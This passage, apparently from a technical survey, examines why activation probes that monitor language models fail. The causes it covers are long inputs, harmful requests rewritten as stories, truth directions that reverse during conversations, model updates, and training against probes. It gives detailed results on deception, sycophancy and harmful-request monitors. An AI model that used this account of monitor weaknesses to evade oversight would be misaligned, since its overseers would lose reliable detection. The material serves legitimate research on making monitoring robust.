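| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
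| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 1.72% | 6.56% |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The first two detectors use a probe vector trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores. The linear probe missed nearly every long attack when it used the mean. With a running average and a maximum, it caught nearly all of them but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. All the percentages in the last column are multiples of 1/61, so that set probably had only 61 conversations. Differences of a few points there mean little, but the jump from 8% to 75% is far too large to be chance.

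**Why the mean fails.** Suppose a harmful request contains 20 tokens that score +5, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is

(20×5 − 80×1) / 100 = 0.2

A harmless text averages −1, so a threshold of −0.4 easily separates it from a short text containing 20 attack tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same 20 tokens raise the average only to about −0.99, so the test misses the attack.

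A lower threshold for long texts would help less as the texts get longer. The gap between the harmful and the harmless average is 120/n for a text of n tokens. If each token's score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average is 1/√n. The gap is then 12 times the noise at 100 tokens, 1.2 times at 10,000, and 0.13 times at 900,000, where the AUROC is about 0.54. Real documents would be even harder to classify, because one codebase can have a higher average score than another for reasons unrelated to attacks.

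Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, because 20 tokens at +5 produce the same maximum however long the text is. But the chance of a false alarm grows with each additional token. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, a 1,000-token request has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, which might be acceptable. A 900,000-token text contains nine such tokens on average, and if they occur independently, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − e⁻⁹, or 99.99%.

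If the noise were normally distributed, raising the threshold from about 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations above the average would bring false alarms on such texts down to 1%. A higher threshold would help less on real texts, because a large codebase may contain a passage that looks just like part of an attack, and a conversation about security probably contains several.

The running average makes the maximum less sensitive to isolated tokens. At each token, the detector averages the token's score with the previous running average. It then uses the highest value the running average reaches. One token at +5 among tokens at −1 raises the running average only to 2, while two in a row raise it to 3.5 and twenty to almost 5. Harmless sentences about hacking can still cause false positives.

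Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The false positive rate on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, the miss rate on attacks 5, and the false positive rate on harmless security questions 2. They gave ordinary requests the most weight because almost all requests are harmless, and security questions the least because they considered an occasional false alarm there acceptable. But the validation data contained only short attacks and short requests unrelated to security, so the thresholds did not account for long inputs or harmless security conversations.

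A different threshold would not have fixed either linear probe. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds. The probe with the running average still flagged 67% of the harmless security conversations and missed 13% of multi-turn attacks instead of 5%. The probe with the mean missed every long attack.

### Better pooling, longer training and a second opinion

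An attention probe takes a weighted average of token scores, using one learned vector to determine each token's weight and another to determine its score. This was not enough for long inputs, because the weights have to add up to one. If each of 20 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they have 99.6% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens but only about 2% in a text of 900,000.

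Kramár and colleagues solved this by computing the weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeping the highest result. This windowed probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged about 1% of harmless long inputs, though it was trained without any long inputs. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at one that takes maxima over the text. Both designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not inner-product tests, and their success may not come from better pooling alone. Taking a maximum is also risky in such designs, since one variant with twice as many learned vectors flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

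The attention probe worked about as well as these designs when its training data included long inputs, but training then cost 22 times as much. The activations no longer fit in the training machines' memory. If each token's activation has 4,096 two-byte entries, the activations for a million-token input take up about 8 gigabytes.

The researchers also combined the windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system accepts requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. When the system sent fewer requests, it still did better than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

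Deferral helps only if the probe's mistakes fall in the uncertain range. In the calculation for the mean, a long attack scores about −0.99 and a long harmless text −1. Both scores fall outside that range, so the attack is never passed to the language model. The probe therefore has to handle the shift reasonably well before the language model can correct its remaining mistakes.

Attackers can also create a shift on purpose. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories, then compared the answers to the stories with the answers to the original requests to check that the rewriting had not made the requests harmless. The windowed probe missed 9% of the plain requests and 42% of the stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% and 21%.

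### Predicting wrong answers on other tasks

The Gemini results cover one feature and a few shifts. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of over 2,000 probes trained to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. Its benchmark, ProbeDrift, tests every probe on the same six datasets but varies how much the training data differs from them. Three of the datasets have short answers, averaging about two words, and three have longer answers or summaries, averaging about 38 words.

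They measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio. The procedure discards answers one by one, starting with those the probe considers least reliable, and records the average correctness of the answers that remain. The area A under the resulting curve is then compared with the areas for a random order and a perfect order:

ratio = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

The ratio is 1 for a perfect probe and about 0 for one that does no better than chance. If the areas are 0.70 for the random order, 0.90 for the perfect order and 0.80 for the probe's order, the ratio is (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.5. Like AUROC, the ratio depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the threshold can't improve it.

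The table gives the results for the most robust probe, which used activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe had 1,800 training examples.

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset used for testing | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
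| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

After the change to a single dataset from a different task, about half of the original performance remained on short answers and almost none on long answers. A much simpler method, which uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer and needs no training, did better on short answers after nearly every shift, with a ratio of 0.57. On long answers, this method was no better than chance either.

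The probe in the table is a four-layer neural network, so the results don't apply directly to inner products. On a smaller version of the benchmark, averaged over two language models, the network scored 0.58 when trained on the same dataset it was tested on and 0.25 when trained on a different task. A linear probe trained by gradual adjustment fell from 0.52 to 0.26, and one computed in a single step by least squares fell from 0.39 to 0.05. The least-squares probe probably did worse because an activation in these models has more entries than there were training examples. Exact least squares can therefore fit the noise in the training data perfectly, whereas gradual training tends to stop before that point.

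The failures seem to come mostly from the direction. Linear probes that Stacey and colleagues fitted separately to each dataset could still predict which answers were correct, so the activations still contained the information. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, the scores from a linear method had a rank correlation of 0.35 with correctness when the method was trained on the same dataset, and between −0.07 and −0.09 when it was trained on other datasets.

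Some of the apparent failure may come from the labels. The main results rely on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. For summaries of news articles, its judgements agreed only weakly with a human's. When GPT-5 graded the answers instead, the probe's ratio on short answers fell from 0.68 to 0.45 between the first and last settings, a smaller relative loss than with AlignScore. On PubMedQA, a probe trained and tested with GPT-5's grades scored 0.69, compared with 0.46 when it was trained on a different task. But when AlignScore graded the answers, a probe trained on GPT-5's grades was slightly worse than chance even on its own dataset, so the two measures apparently define different features for long answers.

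### A probe that learned which exam it was reading

ProbeDrift shows that directions fail to transfer, but it doesn't show what they had detected instead. The likely correlates are easier to see in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained linear and nonlinear probes to grade the proficiency of foreign-language learners, using about 6,000 texts from nine collections in seven languages. The activations came from embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for purposes such as search.

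When the test texts came from the same nine collections as the training data, the probes' average agreement with the human grades was 0.587, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average fell to 0.379 when the researchers left one collection out of the training data and tested on it. The probes' advantage over a baseline that used only text length, sentence length and word length also shrank, from 0.141 to 0.043.

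The collections differ in their mix of grades. Almost all of the Italian texts are at the second or third of the five levels, while only one of the 488 essays in one English collection is below the third. A probe can therefore predict a grade fairly well from the language, the topic or the exam question, but these cues are useless or misleading for a new collection. The baseline's score also fell, so part of the drop may occur because agreement is harder to achieve within a collection that covers only a few grades.

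### Shifts that did little harm

Other probes have kept working well when the inputs changed. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by some distracting text, and then asked for the action paired with one of the nouns. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt could often identify the correct action even when the model's answer was wrong, so disagreement between the probe and the model was a sign of an error.

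The researchers fitted this detector once for each of six models, then changed the task without refitting it. They used new nouns and actions, new distracting text, and a different amount of distraction. They then compared how well the detector and the model's own confidence identified errors. The detector's average advantage in AUROC was 0.12 on the original task. Under these three shifts it was 0.10, and it was positive for every model. When the researchers combined two shifts, the detector kept its advantage for five of the six models. For the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, where it had hardly any advantage to begin with, it became worse than the model's own confidence.

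This is good evidence that a frozen linear probe can work on new kinds of input, but the task was artificial, with single-token answers. The comparison could also hide some deterioration, because the probe's advantage over the model's confidence stays the same if both get worse by the same amount.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested features closer to those people want to monitor and found both good and bad transfer in a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the best AUROC among five probes.

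| Feature | Test data like the training data | New test data | AUROC on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Role-playing | 0.706 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Claims about arithmetic | 0.879 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | Real conversations | 0.774 |

The share of pairs that the sycophancy probe ranks wrongly rose from 2.4% to 12.1%. The paper describes this drop in performance as slight, which understates it. The share for the high-stakes probe rose much more, from 0.4% to 22.6%.

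The paper suggests that its scores are lower than those in earlier work because its model is smaller. This is plausible for deception, since the Apollo Research probe scored 0.964 on the same role-playing scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model. The explanation is less convincing for high stakes, where McKenzie and colleagues found that the same kind of probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. That difference is much smaller than the one the paper is trying to explain.

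### What separates mild shifts from severe ones

Both deception test sets contain deception in unfamiliar scenarios, but only AI Liar keeps the contrast on which the probe was trained. The training data followed the design of the Apollo Research probe, in which only the instructions separate honest from deceptive examples. AI Liar also separates them only by instructions, using a system prompt that describes a situation that makes the answer either honest or a lie. In the role-playing set, the instructions are the same and the answers differ.

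The sycophancy test also kept the same contrast in its training and test data, where a professor states a belief and the assistant either echoes it or corrects it in a single line. Only the subject changed, to arithmetic. The high-stakes probe, by contrast, was trained on single messages that GPT-4o had written and tested on real conversations with many turns. In the experiment with nouns and actions, the words and the distractions changed, but the probe still read the answer to the same kind of question at the same position.

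These cases fit the formula for the gap. If a new subject affects examples with and without the feature equally, it moves both averages by the same vector, so the gap doesn't change. A shift is severe when it changes how the two groups differ or changes the text so much that pooling loses the difference.

The apparent similarity of two datasets can therefore be a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer. In ProbeDrift, the only dataset "of the same task" for all the question-answering tests was a collection of medical questions. On short answers, training on it gave a ratio of 0.26, worse than the 0.32 from training on summaries of chat conversations. Good results on a mild shift are also weak evidence of how a probe will perform on a severe one. A researcher who tested the deception probe only on 54 examples from AI Liar would have concluded that it transfers almost perfectly. The probe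 may have done well there partly because it can recognise instructions to deceive, which would be of little use against a model that deceives without being told to.

### Making the direction more robust

**Varied training data.** If a correlate goes with the feature in one dataset but not in others, training on all of them makes the correlate less useful to the probe. On short answers in ProbeDrift, training on nine other datasets gave 0.46, compared with 0.26 and 0.32 for training on single datasets. On long answers it made no difference, and the language-proficiency probes failed on new collections even after training on eight others. Variety helps only with correlates that vary in the training data. Adding more examples of the same kinds does little. Quadrupling the training data raised the middle-layer probe's ratio after training on a different task only from 0.30 to 0.32.

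**Middle layers and averages.** The final layer prepares the model's next word, so its activations may depend more on the task. In ProbeDrift, a probe on Llama's last layer did nearly as well on short answers as one on the middle layer when trained and tested on the same dataset (0.54 against 0.63). When trained on several datasets from a different task, it did much worse (−0.14 against 0.35). The middle layers were also more robust in most of the other models, though later layers did better in Qwen-2.5-3B. Averaging over the answer's tokens worked about as well as using only the last token on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57), but much better after training on a different task (0.25 against 0.09).

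Both choices show almost no advantage on data like the training set, so someone who picks the layer and the pooling by performance on held-out training examples could easily pick a combination that does poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Testing the candidates on a different kind of dataset would be a better guide. Averaging is not always safer, though, as the results with the Gemini probes showed.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) removed most of the directions a probe could use. They computed the principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model then read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the component reflected deception in a form likely to transfer. They trained the probe on only the highest-rated components.

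The method closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an ideal one trained directly on the test data for a set of reports about insider trading, and 25% for a set where a model deliberately underperforms. For example, if the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.60 and the ideal one 1.00, closing 78% of the gap would give 0.91. Yoo and Skapars found that the directions an ordinary probe relied on most tended to reflect superficial features of the training texts. The method needs no labelled examples of the new kind, but a person or model must recognise which components are superficial.

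*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to a set of anchor examples and trains a probe on those similarities. When the probe was trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another in the same model, this method raised AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753. On a different task, an ordinary probe did just as well.

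**A fallback.** Instead of making the probe more robust, one can use it only on inputs that resemble its training data. Stacey and colleagues measured the resemblance with the Mahalanobis distance,

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where μ is the average training activation and Σ the covariance matrix. This is the distance from the average, with each direction measured relative to how much the training activations vary along it. For the most familiar inputs, their method gives equal weight to the probe and to the model's own confidence in its answer. As the distance grows, the probe's weight shrinks, and it reaches zero for inputs further from the average than half of the training examples.

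On short answers in Llama, combining the probe with the model's confidence scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than either alone. Under the three largest shifts, the combination scored 0.57, the same as the model's confidence, because it no longer used the probe. On long answers, where the model's confidence is useless, falling back on it lowered the score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20 and did not help on unfamiliar data.

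For a feature such as deception, the fallback could be a second language model that reads the text, as it is for uncertain cases in the Gemini system, because the original model's confidence cannot replace a probe. Deferring unfamiliar inputs, as well as those with scores close to the threshold, could also catch some of the inputs that a probe misclassifies with scores far from the threshold.

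## When a direction changes meaning in a conversation or a new model

An inner-product test assumes that its probe vector means the same thing in every use. If a high score means "true" at the start of a conversation, it should still mean "true" fifty messages later and in the next version of the model. New kinds of input can weaken a score, and a direction can also come to mean something else, or even the opposite.

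A reversed score is worse than a noisy one because averaging, the usual remedy for noise, makes the wrong result more consistent. Suppose a truth probe should score true answers above false ones, and the true-minus-false difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 2. If the direction has lost its meaning, the mean difference is 0, and averaging over many questions gives a result near zero, which is a sign that the probe isn't working. If the direction has reversed and the mean difference is −1, the probe scores the false answer higher on 69% of single questions, but the average over 16 questions is higher for false answers 98% of the time.

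### Factuality over the course of a conversation

The clearest reversals appear in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, in which Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) followed a factuality probe through several conversations. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. "Yes" was therefore right as often as "No", and a probe could not succeed by detecting the answer word alone. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity. Others concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

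The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and took the activation at the answer token. This let them score answers the model would not have given. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions, held out the rest, and summarised the results with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −5. The probe's constant cancels in the subtraction, so each question contributes w·(h⁺ − h⁻). A shift that raises all scores equally also cancels, so a positive margin does not show that an old threshold still works.

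The first conversation was only three turns long. The user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the script then gave two examples of wrong answers. Before the conversation, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

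Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had detected which answer the model treated as appropriate, since a chat model's appropriate answers are normally also factual. They therefore refitted the probe on generic questions asked both with and without the opposite-day conversation, always labelling the true answer as factual. They used this more robust probe in their later experiments.

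The direction still reversed when the researchers replayed two scripted conversations as though Gemma had written them. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, factual answers to questions about the conversation's subject scored lower than non-factual ones, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

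| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is the stronger of the two, because the labels for the consciousness questions assume answers that some philosophers would dispute.

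The table uses invented numbers to show how a refit probe can succeed on opposite day and fail in another conversation. It gives the two-dimensional difference h⁺ − h⁻ and its inner product with each of two probe vectors.

| Question | h⁺ − h⁻ | w = (1, 0) | Refitted w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, no conversation | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Generic, opposite day | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Generic, after the chakras conversation | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
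| About chakras, after the chakras conversation | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The refit works on opposite day because the second entry distinguishes the answers there. It fails in the chakras conversation, where only the first entry changes.

### Where the reversal appears

The probe reversed in much the same way when Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation instead of replaying someone else's words. They kept the user's side as close to the original as they could. The choice of layer also made little difference, among layers where factuality could be decoded.

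In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each part. The researchers also added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin for chakras questions then rose most of the way to zero but stayed negative. The margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

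Stories had much less effect. The scores hardly changed after Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them more, but still far less than the conversations did. Explicit fiction apparently changes the probe's meaning little, even when the content is strange.

The reversal seemed to depend on model size. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, possibly because the smaller model makes less use of a long context. The researchers reproduced the reversal in Qwen3 14B with the opposite-day conversation. They could not test the consciousness conversation there, because the model answered only 52% of those questions correctly even without it in the context.

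The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". Without a conversation, adding this direction made the model say "Yes" more often to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model say "No" more often. In the consciousness conversation, the effect stayed the same. These results come from a different token and direction, so they don't show that the reversed factuality direction controls the model's answers.

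### Three readings of the reversal

The reversal could mean that the conversation changed what the model represents as true. It could also mean that the direction never represented truth, but instead tracks what the current speaker would assert. Or the direction might track the beliefs of the character the model is playing, as a novelist can keep track of a character's mistaken beliefs without sharing them.

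All three readings predict that a model playing a guru will give "chakras have spiritual power" a high score. Their predictions differ if the guru lies or if someone else speaks. Suppose that after the chakras conversation someone asks whether chakras have spiritual power, the answer is "No", and a probe scores that answer.

| What the direction follows | The guru lies and answers "No" | A sceptical doctor answers "No" |
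|---|---|---|
| What the model now represents as true | low | low |
| What the current speaker would assert | high | high |
| What the current role believes | low | high |

In the scripted argument, which resembles the case of the doctor, the scores followed the speaker. This is good evidence against a lasting change in what the model represents as true, and Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation. The incomplete recovery after the self-criticism fits that explanation less well, since a model that had simply taken on the role of a critic should have returned to the facts. None of the conversations included a role that lied about its beliefs, so we can't tell whether the scores track what a role says or what it believes.

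The refitted probe scores real facts highly on opposite day, when the model usually says the opposite, which rules out the simplest version of the assertion reading. But a model may treat an instruction to give wrong answers differently from a role that makes sincere but mistaken claims.

### What later experiments add

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested role-play directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They built a truth probe from plain true and false statements. They then had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, and used the probe to score two kinds of statement that are false today. Darwin would have accepted the first kind, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and rejected the second.

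With a suitable prompt, the model always identified itself as the character, but the truth probe's scores did not reverse. False statements that the character would have accepted scored slightly higher relative to the other falsehoods for all 15 characters, but the probe still scored both kinds as false. A separate probe distinguished the two kinds with 95% accuracy, and its cosine with the truth probe was −0.003. More informatively, without role-play the truth probe gave average scores of −1.10 to the beliefs of the character's time and −0.97 to the other falsehoods, compared with 0.41 for statements that were true then and now. Truth and acceptance by the character were therefore separate features in this model.

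This shows that role-play alone does not always reverse a truth probe, but it does not explain Gemma's reversal. The Darwin prompts described a person, whereas the chakras conversation had the model itself assert the disputed claims, turn after turn. The models and training data also differed. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, but this probably does not explain the reversal, because the results hardly changed when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

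In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a direction that follows what a speaker is supposed to say. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements. Because the user then expects falsehoods, the researchers labelled true statements as lies. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth did little better than chance with these labels. But a probe trained on all their datasets did well on every one, so it must have scored true statements highly in ordinary text and false ones highly after the instruction to be dishonest.

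The refit on Gemma also worked, using the opposite labels, which counted real facts as factual even on opposite day. Activations can apparently support one direction for the facts and another for the expected answer, though these results come from different models. The labels determine which direction a researcher finds, but they can't separate the two if the expected answer is always true in the training data.

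*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested whether a probe follows truth or the answer a model sticks to. Tran fitted a probe for correctness to models' first answers to short factual questions, then applied it unchanged to their answers after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model corrected a mistake, as a truth probe's should. But it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again. The effect held on new questions and also appeared with a nonlinear probe. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support once Tran had cleaned up the model's answers, but in four other models the effect did not hold on new questions. The assertion reading may therefore be right for only some models and probes.

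Roles and beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, because a probe for missing information reversed in ordinary task conversations. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise single questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. They then tested the probes on 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time. In three of four models, the probes' AUROC in the middle and late layers was 0.20 to 0.55. In most conversations, the probes indicated one or two turns too early that the model had enough information. New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, so the activations still contained the information, although a classifier that used only the words did equally well.

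Truth probes should be somewhat sensitive to context, since earlier sentences can change whether a later one is true. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that they also responded to context that should have made no difference. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that even asking a model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the directions that probes find, although this instruction could make the probes generalize better.

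### How rotation weakens a probe

Changing the model raises the same problem, because further training can move the activations while the probe vector stays where it was. Suppose the average activations with and without a feature are a distance D apart along a unit vector u, and the probe vector is w = u. Further training rotates this difference by an angle θ towards a perpendicular unit vector v. The new difference is

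D(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

Its inner product with u is D cos θ, because u·u = 1 and u·v = 0. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the separation between the average scores, measured in standard deviations, falls from D/σ to (D/σ) cos θ. For normally distributed scores, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The table starts from a separation of 2. The threshold gives 5% false positives, and the average score without the feature stays the same.

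| Rotation | cos θ | Separation | AUROC | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 17° | 0.96 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 61% |
| 35° | 0.82 | 1.64 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 120° | −0.5 | −1 | 0.24 | 0.4% |

A small rotation of the feature's direction away from the probe does little harm because the cosine changes slowly near 0°. At 35°, the AUROC is still high, but the probe already misses half the cases. Beyond 90°, the score reverses sign.

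### From base models to their successors

In October 2026, Tsatsos measured both the rotation and its effect on probes for harmful requests. The study used four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. The reasoning model was made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on the base model's activations, averaged over a prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to the successors, using the XSTest prompts and always testing on types of prompt absent from the probes' training data.

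| Base model | AUROC on base | On distilled | Rotation | On chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The rotation is the angle between the difference-in-means directions in the two models. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by amounts similar to the direction for harmful requests, so the rotation was not specific to harmful requests. The size of the rotation also did not predict how the AUROC changed.

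A probe can gain AUROC despite a rotation if the classes are further apart in the successor. To allow for this, Tsatsos compared each transferred probe with one trained on the successor. By the cosine rule, the transferred probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. A likely reason is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe vector, where it cannot affect the score. The difference is suggestive at best, because it comes from four models and only 450 prompts.

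The thresholds transferred less well. On a second set of prompts, the AUROC again changed little (−0.015 to +0.053). But with the original threshold, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the distilled models, up from 29–42% in the base models.

### When a reused probe fails

Other kinds of training do more damage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a 2026 paper on explaining activations, reports that probes fitted to a model in the middle of training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also gives a repair that needs no labels. One runs the same texts through both versions and fits an affine map from the new activations to the old ones:

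h_old ≈ A h_new + c

The old test then becomes w·(A h_new + c), which equals (Aᵀw)·h_new plus a constant, so it is still an inner-product test, with Aᵀw as its probe vector. This adjustment restored the probes in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss, so the cosine rule describes only part of what training does.

Whether a direction keeps its meaning in a new model can also depend on the token where it is tested. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on recognising a text's authorship. Probes at the text's own tokens changed little with post-training, but probes at the last token, where the model forms its answer, transferred only partly. For newspaper texts in Gemma 3 4B, almost nothing transferred at the last token.

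Sturgeon and colleagues found that how much fine-tuning changes a model's truth direction depends on the kind of fine-tuning. After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers, its truth direction had a cosine of 0.82 with the original at layer 56 and 0.97 at layer 30. A more thorough method of character training lowered the cosine at layer 56 to 0.40. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general, gave cosines of 0.35 to 0.58 in three models.

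The cosine between the original probe and a refitted one can exaggerate how much the direction has changed, because two probes fitted separately may differ by chance. After the thorough character training, the original probe measured a shift of only 0.04 towards the character's false beliefs, on a scale from the average false statement to the average true one. A refitted probe measured 0.20. Keeping the original direction and updating only its scale gave 0.39, so the direction still worked but its scale was out of date.

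A frozen probe is at particular risk of failing when developers train a model against it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probe's scores for harmful answers drifted below its fixed threshold during this training, although a newly trained probe could still have separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

### Checks for a changed meaning

**Reference questions during use.** A monitor can keep a set of questions with known answers, periodically append them to a copy of the conversation, and check that correct answers still score higher than incorrect ones. These positive controls should reveal a general reversal in the current context, like the one on opposite day.

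Generic questions can miss a reversal confined to one subject. In the chakras conversation, they still had a comfortable margin and the model answered 95% of them correctly, but it got every question about chakras wrong. Adding more generic questions would only have made the false reassurance more convincing. Questions about the subject of the conversation would have caught the problem, but someone has to write them and know the answers, which is hardest for the disputed claims people most want to check. Checking a deception probe this way would require examples of deception that fit the current conversation.

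The check might also change what it measures, since Lampinen and colleagues could not rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing. It can also give false alarms. The generic margin fell after the model criticised itself, even though the model still answered generic questions accurately.

After each model update, training a new probe on the new model's activations for the old labelled texts corrects for rotation and provides a new threshold. In Tsatsos's experiments, the new probe's AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused probe's. Even when the gain is that small, resetting the threshold may be worthwhile.

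Refitting cannot detect a change that happens within a conversation, and a refitted probe that does well on the old texts may still do worse on others. Ying and colleagues trained truth probes the same way on base and chat versions of Llama and tested them on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Similarly, the affine map restores access to the information the old probe used, but it cannot show whether the new model also represents the feature in another way.

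Keeping the old probe for comparison is useful. If the old and new probes give different results on many texts, those texts show where the update changed something.

A probe trained on many conversations, roles and instructions has to use a direction that works in all of them. This training fixed the reversal on opposite day and the failure on conversations with missing information. It also lets researchers choose labels that separate the truth from the expected answer.

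The chakras reversal happened even though researchers had already refitted the probe in this way, so success in two contexts is weak evidence that a probe will work in a third. A stricter test is to hold out whole conversations on subjects absent from the training data and check whether the probe still ranks their answers correctly at the last turn.
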